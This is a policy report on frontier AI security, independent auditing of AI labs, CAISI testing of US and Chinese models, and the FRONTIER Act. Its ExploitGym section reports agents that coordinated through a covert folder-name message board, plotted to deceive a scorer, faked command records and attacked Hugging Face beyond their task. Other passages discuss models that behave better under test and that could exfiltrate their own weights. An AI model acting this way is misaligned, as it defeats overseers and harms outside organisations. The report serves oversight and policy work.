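| Permitted rate | Full copy (2 TB) | Compressed copy (0.5 TB) |
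|---|---|---|
| 1 MB per second | 23 days | 6 days |
| 10 MB per second | 2.3 days | 14 hours |
| 100 MB per second | 5.6 hours | 1.4 hours |

The limit gives the company time to notice a theft, though it does not make theft impossible. Guards who review unusual traffic once a day would have many chances to catch a transfer that lasts 23 days but might miss one that lasts six hours.

The calculation is the same if the model is the sender. The SL5 Task Force treats misaligned models as a distinct form of insider threat, one that may sabotage research or copy itself out. Lisa Thiergart, who leads the group, says it aims to keep unsafe models out of hostile hands and to contain loss of control long enough for researchers to develop better alignment methods (Foresight Institute, *Lisa Thiergart*).

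A company that sells access to its model will struggle to keep a strict limit on outgoing data. If 100,000 customers each receive 50 tokens (word fragments of about four bytes) per second, the service sends out 20 megabytes per second. A thief who took over the whole channel could remove the full weights in 28 hours, while hiding them in 1% of the traffic would take almost four months. The company therefore has to watch for disguised data as well as limit the total. A strict limit is easier to set on a model that has no outside customers yet.

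The limit also has to cover every copy of the weights. If ten data centres hold the same weights and each may send 1 megabyte per second, a thief with access to all ten can take a tenth from each and finish in 2.3 days. Nor does the limit stop someone from carrying the weights out on a portable drive, which can easily hold 2 terabytes. And a data limit on the building protects little while copies are kept outside it. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own computers and laptops, but expected companies to keep them increasingly inside data centres.

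A misaligned model may be able to do harm without its weights ever leaving the company. It could misuse the company's own chips, interfere with the training of its successor, or attack other organisations with a few kilobytes of commands. Somebody therefore has to look at what the model is doing, and strict security can make that harder.

### How security can hide a fault

A company that moves towards SL5 will reduce the number of people who can access the weights, check their backgrounds, and cut the most sensitive computers off from outside networks. Each step is a reasonable defense against spies, but together they can leave a small group of employees, all with a stake in the company's success, as the only people who know how its strongest model behaves.

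The pressure for secrecy goes beyond weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five security levels to the techniques and know-how behind a model. It identifies 44 ways to steal this knowledge and notes that some of it can be learned from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Unlike weights, the knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's memories. A company that acted on these findings would restrict who could see how it trains its models, but an assessor needs that information to work out why a model developed an unwanted behavior.

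Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that, until recently, external testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo, which tests models for deception, gives three reasons why this is too late. Some of the worst failures could happen while a company is using the model internally, before release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

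### What each kind of access reveals

"Audit access" can mean anything from a chat window to a desk in the company's office:

| What assessors can see | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Dangerous abilities, common failures | Rare behaviour, behaviour the model hides during tests |
| Weights and internal activity | Signs that the model recognises a test, or knows something it does not say | What the company does with the model |
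| Training records and earlier versions | When a bad habit appeared and what rewarded it | Work the company did not record |
| Logs of internal use | What the model did when it was doing real work | Activity outside the logs, altered records |
| Staff and decision records | Ignored warnings, pressure to release | What nobody wrote down or will admit |

Logs are particularly useful for finding rare failures. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in one task out of 10,000. An assessor who runs 1,000 test tasks has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. If a company's staff give the model 10 million tasks, the logs would contain about 1,000 cases, though somebody would have to search them properly to find them.

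An assessor can also learn more from testing a model's answers by asking the company questions. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the replies made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. The method is cheap and reveals few secrets, but it relies on the company's honesty.

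### What investigators found at OpenAI

The best test so far of deeper access came after a serious accident. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found each other, and hundreds then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

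OpenAI allowed two METR employees and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes how it happened:

1. An estimated 30 to 40% of the practice programs could not be broken through the specified flaw, so many agents had an impossible task and looked for ways to cheat.
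2. The agents could install software from a shared store called Artifactory. One discovered that it could create folders there, and that other agents could read the folder names. It used a name to ask for help.
3. About 1,200 agents eventually joined this improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.
4. They worked out how to generate the flags but believed, wrongly, that an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify cheats. They set up joint projects to deceive it.
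5. Looking for information about the scorer, about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They recognised that it was outside their assigned task.

Some agents also learned to fake their own records. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7% of those the team examined, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. The examples were small tests. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, wrote in a summary that the agents were mostly trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

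A test of released models would very likely have missed this, because about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The investigators also needed to see the agents' private reasoning, because actions alone would not have shown why the agents joined the attack.

A limit on outgoing data would not have made much difference either, because the agents coordinated through folder names, broke into another company with commands and small files, and did not try to take any weights out.

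### What the investigators could not see

The team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. It received about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. It could not query the internal model that had caused most of the trouble. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was sensible, since the model had just helped attack another company, but it meant nobody could run the obvious experiments, such as giving the model a solvable task to see whether it still cheated.

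OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation. The team could answer seven questions about what the agents had done and why, but it could not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. Agents had been using improvised message boards in training since May, and they continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the investigation covered neither.

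Some of the most important questions for the public are on that excluded list. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had admitted early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Fortune (2026) asked why OpenAI did not stop the exercise after discovering that agents had built a message board. METR could not answer, and it did not see OpenAI's own account before publication. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. This provides some reassurance, although those advisers worked for OpenAI.

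The investigators got more access when they asked for it. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out the gaps, it supplied an overlapping set of 1,196, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. METR says the later visits led it to expand and revise the report significantly. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, the public would have received a less accurate account that was still labeled "independent".

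Even with access to the transcripts, three people could not read them all. Many ran to millions of tokens. At an average of 3 million, 1,300 transcripts would contain roughly 3 billion words, which would take one person about 100 years to read full time. The team instead used AI agents, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself been responsible for about 5% of the activity. These helpers made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was deceptive. METR acknowledges that its method would not reliably have held up if the helpers had deliberately lied.

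Auditors should be able to check this material with AI models from a different developer, which are less likely to share the faults of the model under review. But this would send one company's secrets to a competitor's model unless that model ran inside the secured site.

### Grading how much an audit proves

A company can call almost any outside test an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how far to trust the result. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser, leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes such audits.

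| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, a view of the whole organisation | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions about the company's honesty | Not yet feasible |
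| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The difference between the lower and upper levels is mostly about deception. In an interview for the legal publication Lawfare, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen fitted cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. An AI company could similarly show auditors a well-behaved model and use a different one. A misaligned model might also behave well only during the test, without anyone at the company knowing.

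AAL-4 would also be useful in a rivalry future. The Decoder reports that AVERI's proposal describes it as "treaty-grade", meaning a foreign government could rely on the result. An audit system that begins with American companies could therefore provide part of what an agreement with China would need, although Beijing would want a say in choosing the auditors.

The Hugging Face investigation is hard to place on this scale. The transcripts gave the team an unusually deep view of the agents' behaviour, but the team had to take OpenAI's word on several matters, including that the transcripts were unredacted and that the company had wiped an earlier message board. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the organisation as a whole, including security and decisions about safety, which OpenAI had put out of scope.

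They also want each finding to include the conditions under which it stops being valid, because a company may change a model, its software or its safeguards within days of an audit. They recommend periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, automatic monitoring of the rest, and a new review after a major release or incident.

### Letting auditors in without letting secrets out

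Several arrangements let outsiders examine a model without weakening its security very much. They protect different things, so a company would probably need more than one.

The most direct approach is for auditors to work in the company's building, on its computers, and leave with conclusions instead of files. The weights then never go to a second organisation, which might have weaker defences. Brundage and colleagues suggest that some members of an audit team could view the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, while the rest work from less sensitive evidence. However, a company that supplies the auditors' computers could, in principle, see what they read and write. The audit agreement should therefore forbid such monitoring or give auditors a separate place for their notes.

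The company can also vet the auditors, as it vets its own engineers with similar access. But it could use vetting to choose friendly critics, and requiring American security clearance would exclude many capable foreign researchers. A body controlled by neither the company nor the auditors could instead do the vetting against published criteria, with the company allowed to object to a person only for a stated security reason.

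Sealed tests suit cases where the company does not want to reveal its model's weights and the auditor does not want to reveal the test, because the company could train the model to pass it. Confidential computing can keep both hidden and release only the result, as in the UK AI Security Institute's pilot with Anthropic. IAPS wants the US government to prioritize research on this technology and to run a small pilot of secure inference, which means answering users' requests while protecting the weights.

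A sealed test covers only the questions that someone thought to ask. It can check whether a model will help design a pathogen, but it would not have revealed a message board made of folder names. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly. Such summaries may help with routine documents, but METR's experience with its AI helpers is a reason not to depend on them after an accident.

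Finally, the parties need to agree on publication rules before anyone knows what the audit will find. For the Hugging Face report, OpenAI could remove any non-public information apart from the scope and general terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, although the private version had more than 100. METR was able to state on the first page whether OpenAI had removed anything important, which is a useful safeguard because it helps readers take omissions into account.

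These arrangements are easier to build into a new secure site than to add later. The SL5 standard concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because they take years to prepare. Rooms for auditors, protected hardware for sealed tests and a group of vetted people also take years. If companies plan for SL5 without providing for audits, the move to higher security could end outside scrutiny when the models are most dangerous.

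### Have companies kept their September promises?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", outside assessors who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would do the same.

Anthropic has kept much of its promise. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment staff. Anthropic is also encouraging employees to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues.

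The publication terms are better than those METR had agreed with OpenAI in July. Anthropic cannot block METR's reports, and it can ask for removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged advice and details of a model's architecture. METR may tell readers what kind of information is missing and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic has created three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic's "independent evaluators" therefore work under very different arrangements, and it helps to know which tier a finding came from.

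Anthropic compares the top tier to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison counts against the company, because banks get whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says, and much of their time will go on keeping up with internal documents. He is right that six people cannot cover a whole lab, but they can investigate a few important questions thoroughly, as three did at OpenAI. If they found nothing, that would be weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

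OpenAI has done less. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, for a first phase of embedded assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but concludes that the arrangement does not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented it as fulfilling a weaker commitment made at the White House. It may still use the first phase as a step towards employee-level access, but it has not said so in the terms Altman used in September.

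### The White House Accord and the law

That commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Anthropic describes the relevant part as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. If that summary is accurate, a company could comply by hiring an evaluator for a narrow review and controlling what the evaluator published. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, also points out that the Accord is voluntary. A company that withdraws would therefore lose some reputation but break no law.

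State legislators have begun to include provisions for auditors in legislation, such as Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405. The California bill, as it stood in 2025, dealt more with auditors than with companies. It proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and accept reports of misconduct. This would help buyers avoid incompetent or dishonest auditors, but a register alone cannot give auditors access to a company.

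Legislation would be most useful where voluntary arrangements are weakest. It could require a minimum level of access for the most capable models, stop companies excluding their safeguards from an investigation, and protect the auditor's right to publish. Brundage and colleagues add that governments could require audits when they buy AI systems for sensitive work such as health and defence. This would not require a general AI law, and the largest developers would have a commercial reason to comply.

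### Does every auditor help a spy?

An intelligence service could recruit or plant an auditor, and the Mythos Preview breach shows that unauthorized people can use an outside partner's access. How much risk auditors add depends on how many people already have access.

Suppose that each person with access has a 0.1% chance of helping a spy in a given year, and that the chances are independent. Adding six auditors then has this effect:

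| People with access | Chance of at least one leak before | Chance after adding six auditors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 63.5% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The security objection to letting in outside auditors becomes stronger as a company's security improves. If 1,000 employees can reach the secrets, six auditors add little risk, and a company that refuses them on security grounds should first explain why so many employees need access. At an SL5 site where only 20 people can reach the secrets, the same six auditors raise the risk by about 30%.

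Auditors rarely need a copy of the model's weights, which is what a spy wants most. They can question the model, study its internal activity and read its records without being able to copy the weights. A data limit applies to an auditor's terminal as it does to everyone else's. Know-how is harder to protect, since an auditor can remember a technique. Companies can reduce the loss by letting only some of the audit team see the most valuable methods. Protecting know-how is presumably one reason Anthropic reserves the right to remove details of model architecture from METR's reports.

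Auditors may also improve security by checking whether a company's defences are as good as it claims. Brundage and colleagues include model theft among the four categories of risk that an audit should cover, along with deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

### Auditors who depend on the company

The other main objection is that a company will not keep inviting auditors who embarrass it. METR is unusually frank about this. It takes no payment for its assessments, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the Hugging Face investigation. It says its work depends on good relations with companies, and that it worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders after future accidents. These considerations affected its judgement calls in drafting and editing the report, although it stands by its substantive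 conclusions.

There is no reason to think METR hid a serious finding, but dependence on the company could affect what an auditor emphasizes, and some investigations may never happen because the company does not ask for them. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that companies systematically log incidents of this kind and have independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the company's own investigation. If a rule set in advance determined which incidents qualified, an auditor would not have to stay on good terms with the company to be called in.

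Direct payment creates a more familiar conflict of interest. Anthropic will fund the work of its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would not meet that standard. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company.

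Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient reviewer, and wait before moving between an audit job and a job at an AI company. A separate body would set standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for American financial auditors. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the company under review.

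Some of these authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would gain from wider use of audits, and AVERI has accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies. These interests don't make their proposals wrong, but they are a good reason to let an outside body decide who qualifies as an auditor. That body could also appoint the auditors and pay them from a common fund, financed by a levy on the largest developers. The companies would still bear the cost, but none could dismiss an auditor for a report it disliked.

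## Government capacity to test AI systems

Auditors inside an AI company see what the company has agreed to show them, and they depend on the company to invite them back. A government can instead build its own laboratory. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Britain has the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both test advanced models for dangerous abilities, often before public release.

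Such a laboratory is a good candidate for a measure that serves both futures, because much of what it learns about how a hostile state could use a model also applies to a model acting on its own. The laboratory's weaknesses are mostly practical. Neither institute can force a company to hand over a model, and by November 2026 CAISI had a budget of $10 million a year, no permanent head and no recent publications.

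### How the institutes get a model

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name in June 2025 and in the autumn of 2026 renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its published evaluations carry the name CAISI.

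American companies give CAISI access by agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements since 2024, and in May 2026 CAISI announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. An evaluation under these agreements works roughly as follows:

1. The developer provides the model before release, frequently with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can find out what it is able to do and not only what it refuses to do.
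2. CAISI tests abilities that matter for national security, mainly in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. It can do this in classified facilities.
3. Specialists from other agencies may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that CAISI convenes.
4. CAISI shares information with the developer, which can then choose to change the product.
5. CAISI may test the model again after release.

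Chinese models are easier to obtain because DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai have published the weights of their main models, which CAISI can download without permission. CAISI has also published its findings on these models, whereas its results on unreleased American models go mostly to the developer and to federal agencies. The public therefore knows more about CAISI's assessments of Chinese models than of American ones.

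The agreements are voluntary. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted in May that CAISI also lacks permanent legal standing. An administration could therefore presumably close it without asking Congress. A June 2026 executive order was meant to give the government more visibility into models before release, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. UK AISI, part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also depends on the companies' consent.

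### One laboratory for both pictures

A cyber range is an isolated imitation of an organisation's network, where testers can let a model attempt an attack without hurting anyone. If the model can get from one ordinary computer to the organisation's secret files, a foreign intelligence service could use it to do the same. The model could also do it unprompted, if its training had given it a reason to. Most of a testing body's other resources have two uses as well:

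| Resource | What it can show about a rival | What it can show about a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber range | How far an attacker could get with the model's help | Whether an agent attacks systems outside its task |
| Model without safeguards | What a thief would have after stripping the safeguards | What the model could do if its restraints failed |
| Specialists in biology and hacking | Whether the model's advice would help a weapons programme | How much harm the model could do without human experts |
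| Secure computing | Whether the model knows things that states keep secret | How a model behaves when it is too dangerous to test elsewhere |
| Methods for finding backdoors | Whether a foreign developer hid a harmful function in the model | Whether training accidentally produced a hidden aim |

MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* lists CAISI's tasks from June 2025, which already include looking for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. A tester who finds that a model acts harmfully under certain conditions may not know whether somebody planted the behaviour or it emerged in training, but would use much the same tools to find it in either case.

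The overlap is incomplete because what a model can do differs from what it tends to do. Testers measure ability by telling the model to attack and recording how far it gets. They can measure inclination by giving it a narrow task, leaving other systems within reach, and counting how often it attacks them. OpenAI designed its July 2026 ExploitGym exercise to measure ability, but the attack on Hugging Face revealed inclination. That summer, agents in some of UK AISI's runs also took unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

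A model's inclinations are also more expensive to measure than its abilities. One success in ten attempts is enough to prove that a model has an ability. But if a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, testers would need around 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once, and each run of a long task can take hours of computing. A laboratory with enough money to test for the rivalry question may therefore not have enough for the misalignment question, even if it has the right people and equipment.

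### What the tests found about Chinese models

In 2025 CAISI compared DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4), according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. It used 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and the American models did better on almost all of them. CAISI also judged DeepSeek's models weaker on cost, security and adoption, and raised concerns about censorship.

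In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it the most capable Chinese model it had assessed, but still about eight months behind the leading American models on CAISI's combined measure (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). Most outside estimates are similar, at seven to nine months.

Hacking ability matters more to security officials than a model's general average. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested this ability in Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, using two kinds of task. One was ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 did better than Z.ai's GLM-5.2 but failed at the hardest levels, where it was well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

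The second was a simulated attack on a company network, divided into steps. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, which the institutes had considered the open-weight model with the strongest hacking abilities as of June 2026, reached step 11, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so the gap in skill between Kimi K3 and the American models is probably larger than it looks.

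The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone directed it and gave it initial access to the network. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did but seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models. Safeguards matter less for open-weight models because users can remove them.

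Evaluating both unreleased American models and Chinese open-weight models gives defenders a rough timetable. If CAISI finds a new hacking ability in an American model and open-weight models gain it eight months later, banks and power companies have about eight months to fix the flaws that such a model could exploit. Those fixes help against both a hostile state and a runaway AI agent. But the average lag may be a poor guide to the lag for any single ability, and the timetable is of little use if CAISI doesn't tell defenders what it has found.

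### Ten million dollars a year

CAISI has $10 million, about an eighth of the annual budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). That puts UK AISI's budget at roughly $80 million a year, although the companies it tests are mostly American.

The Institute for Progress has proposed 184 staff and $84 million a year for CAISI, which would bring it level with its British counterpart. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, has suggested $50–100 million. The two groups have very different politics but propose similar sums, so disagreement about whether CAISI needs more money is unlikely to be the obstacle to increasing its budget.

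The Institute for Progress's figures work out to about $457,000 per employee, including computing and other costs. At that rate, $10 million pays for 22 people. Suppose testing a model properly takes a team of six one month. Twenty-two people could form three teams, with four people left to design new tests, study Chinese models and run the office. A fourth model that arrived in the same month would have to wait or be released untested. A staff of 184 could form 20 teams, with 64 people left for other work.

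CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the administration removed Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, four days after he started. White House officials reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration, though he had given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, has since been acting director, as Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reported. Specialists with well-paid jobs at AI companies now have good reason to hesitate before joining CAISI.

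In November 2026 New York started its own testing programme at Binghamton University, with more than 80 scientists and computing power from a $500 million partnership. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the programme can study only what companies disclose publicly. It therefore lacks the access to unreleased models that CAISI has but is too short-staffed to use fully.

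### Closer to the White House

CAISI's place in government has been changing since October 2026. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report in The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, then national cyber director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

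A reasonable argument for the change is that testers whose findings reach the president's advisers quickly could have more influence, and perhaps more money, than they had at NIST. A White House official also told The Information that coordination with the Commerce Department had been difficult. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute results that are awkward for the industry.

Cairncross then lost his job. Jay Clayton is his temporary replacement, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. Clayton is also director of national intelligence and chairs the White House Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up to keep the United States ahead in AI. If the reporting lines described in October still apply, he is also one of the two officials the testers answer to. He would see evidence of a dangerous American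 model early, but acting on it might mean slowing the programme he leads.

By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped releasing its reports. The administration has not publicly explained the halt.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Tests before release miss what happens later or inside the company. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require developers to report some of it. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

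The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. All developers of such models have some duties. "Large" developers, which have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million, have more. The most apply to "very large" ones, which have spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion. The main duties in the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) are these:

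| Duty | Who | When |
|---|---|---|
| Report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department | All | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened |
| Tell law enforcement, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All | Within 24 hours of discovery |
| Publish a report on a new model and its risk assessments | All | By the time of release |
| Send the department a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Large and very large | Every three months, unless they agree another schedule |
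| Hire an outside auditor to check compliance with the company's own safety plan | Large and very large | Every year |
| Let a licensed verifier assess whether that plan is adequate | Very large | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |

The definition of a critical safety incident covers both rivalry and misalignment. One trigger is unauthorised access to a model's weights, which is mostly a rivalry concern. Two others are loss of control and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The fourth is actual catastrophic harm. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the first three require no harm, so officials could learn of a problem while it was still small. An earlier draft of the legislation would have given companies 15 days to report an incident.

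The definition might not cover the message boards that OpenAI's agents used in training for two months before the Hugging Face attack. A message board is not obviously a deception or a loss of control, so the company could have decided it had nothing to report. The break-in would probably have counted as loss of control, but the bill doesn't define that phrase. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, compares the problem with a 2022 law on reporting cyber attacks, under which officials still hadn't settled on a definition of a reportable incident four years later. The quarterly summaries might have helped more, because they cover models that a company uses only internally.

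Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. Congress would receive only anonymised totals once a year, starting in 2028. CAISI's testers should have access, since an incident at one company is the best guide to what to test for at the others.

A violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million a day. A developer at the bottom of the top tier has revenue of about $4.6 million a day, so the fine could take roughly a fifth of it. For the largest companies, the share would be much smaller.

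The Commerce Secretary could also restrict or suspend a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. A developer could demand a hearing, where the government would have to justify the order. The department would need its own evidence to do that, so the power to stop a model is worth little without the capacity to test it. An agency that might be able to field only three teams would have little time to gather that evidence in 45 days.

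### Where the bill stands

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September he hoped for a hearing in November and a combined AI bill ready for a vote in December. Democrats then won both houses of Congress. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte.

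Her version would require more incident reporting, and would add disclosure and audits where AI systems help build their successors. It would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, whereas the July text would stop states from adding any new duties on catastrophic risk.

Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs. Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, is likely to chair the Energy and Commerce Committee in the new Congress, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026).

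A separate bill by Obernolte would write CAISI into law and authorise its funding. The House Science Committee approved it on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). None of the 11 AI bills that the committee approved over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte's bill matters at least as much for testing as the FRONTIER Act, because the FRONTIER Act would give the right to see a company's unredacted records to private verifiers, according to its sponsors' summary.

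### Access that a company can refuse

Any company can leave its agreement with CAISI, and those with the most to hide have the strongest incentive to do so. The September accord between Trump and six technology companies doesn't change this. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the signatories have since promised to appoint internal teams and outside auditors by the end of 2026, and an oversight committee is to meet by 31 January 2027. But the administration has not said how it will check that they comply.

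A legal right of access would close the gap if Congress wrote it carefully. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal for compulsory CAISI evaluations before release. CAISI could not have blocked a release, and a company could have gone ahead if the tests were not finished by a deadline. An understaffed agency would often miss the deadline, so companies could often release models before testing was complete. The testing period should start when the company has delivered everything the testers need, and CAISI should be able to extend it by giving written reasons.

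The law would also have to specify what companies must deliver. Today they often supply models without safeguards because they want to cooperate, but a company that complied only because it had to might supply the public version. Access should cover models in internal use too, or a developer could run a dangerous system for months without having to give the government access to it.

Companies might also benefit from clear rules. In June 2026 the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting Anthropic after a dispute involving its models and the Pentagon. A company may find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" request from a department that can impose such restrictions. A statutory right of access with stated limits would make access more certain for testers and less arbitrary for companies.

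### Results that suit American industry

CAISI's 2025 mission includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and helping to ensure American dominance of international AI standards. Lutnick presented the DeepSeek report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*. A Chinese official or a European buyer could fairly wonder whether CAISI would publish a result unflattering to American AI.

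There is little sign that CAISI has falsified anything. Its estimate of an eight-month gap agrees with estimates from outside the government, and UK AISI put its name to the Kimi K3 findings. Selective comparison and publication is a more plausible problem. The DeepSeek evaluation compared R1, released in January 2025, with GPT-5, released that August, although it also included DeepSeek's newer V3.1. It also scored adoption, which measures commercial success rather than safety. Most importantly, CAISI published its criticism of Chinese models while keeping most of its findings on unreleased American models private.

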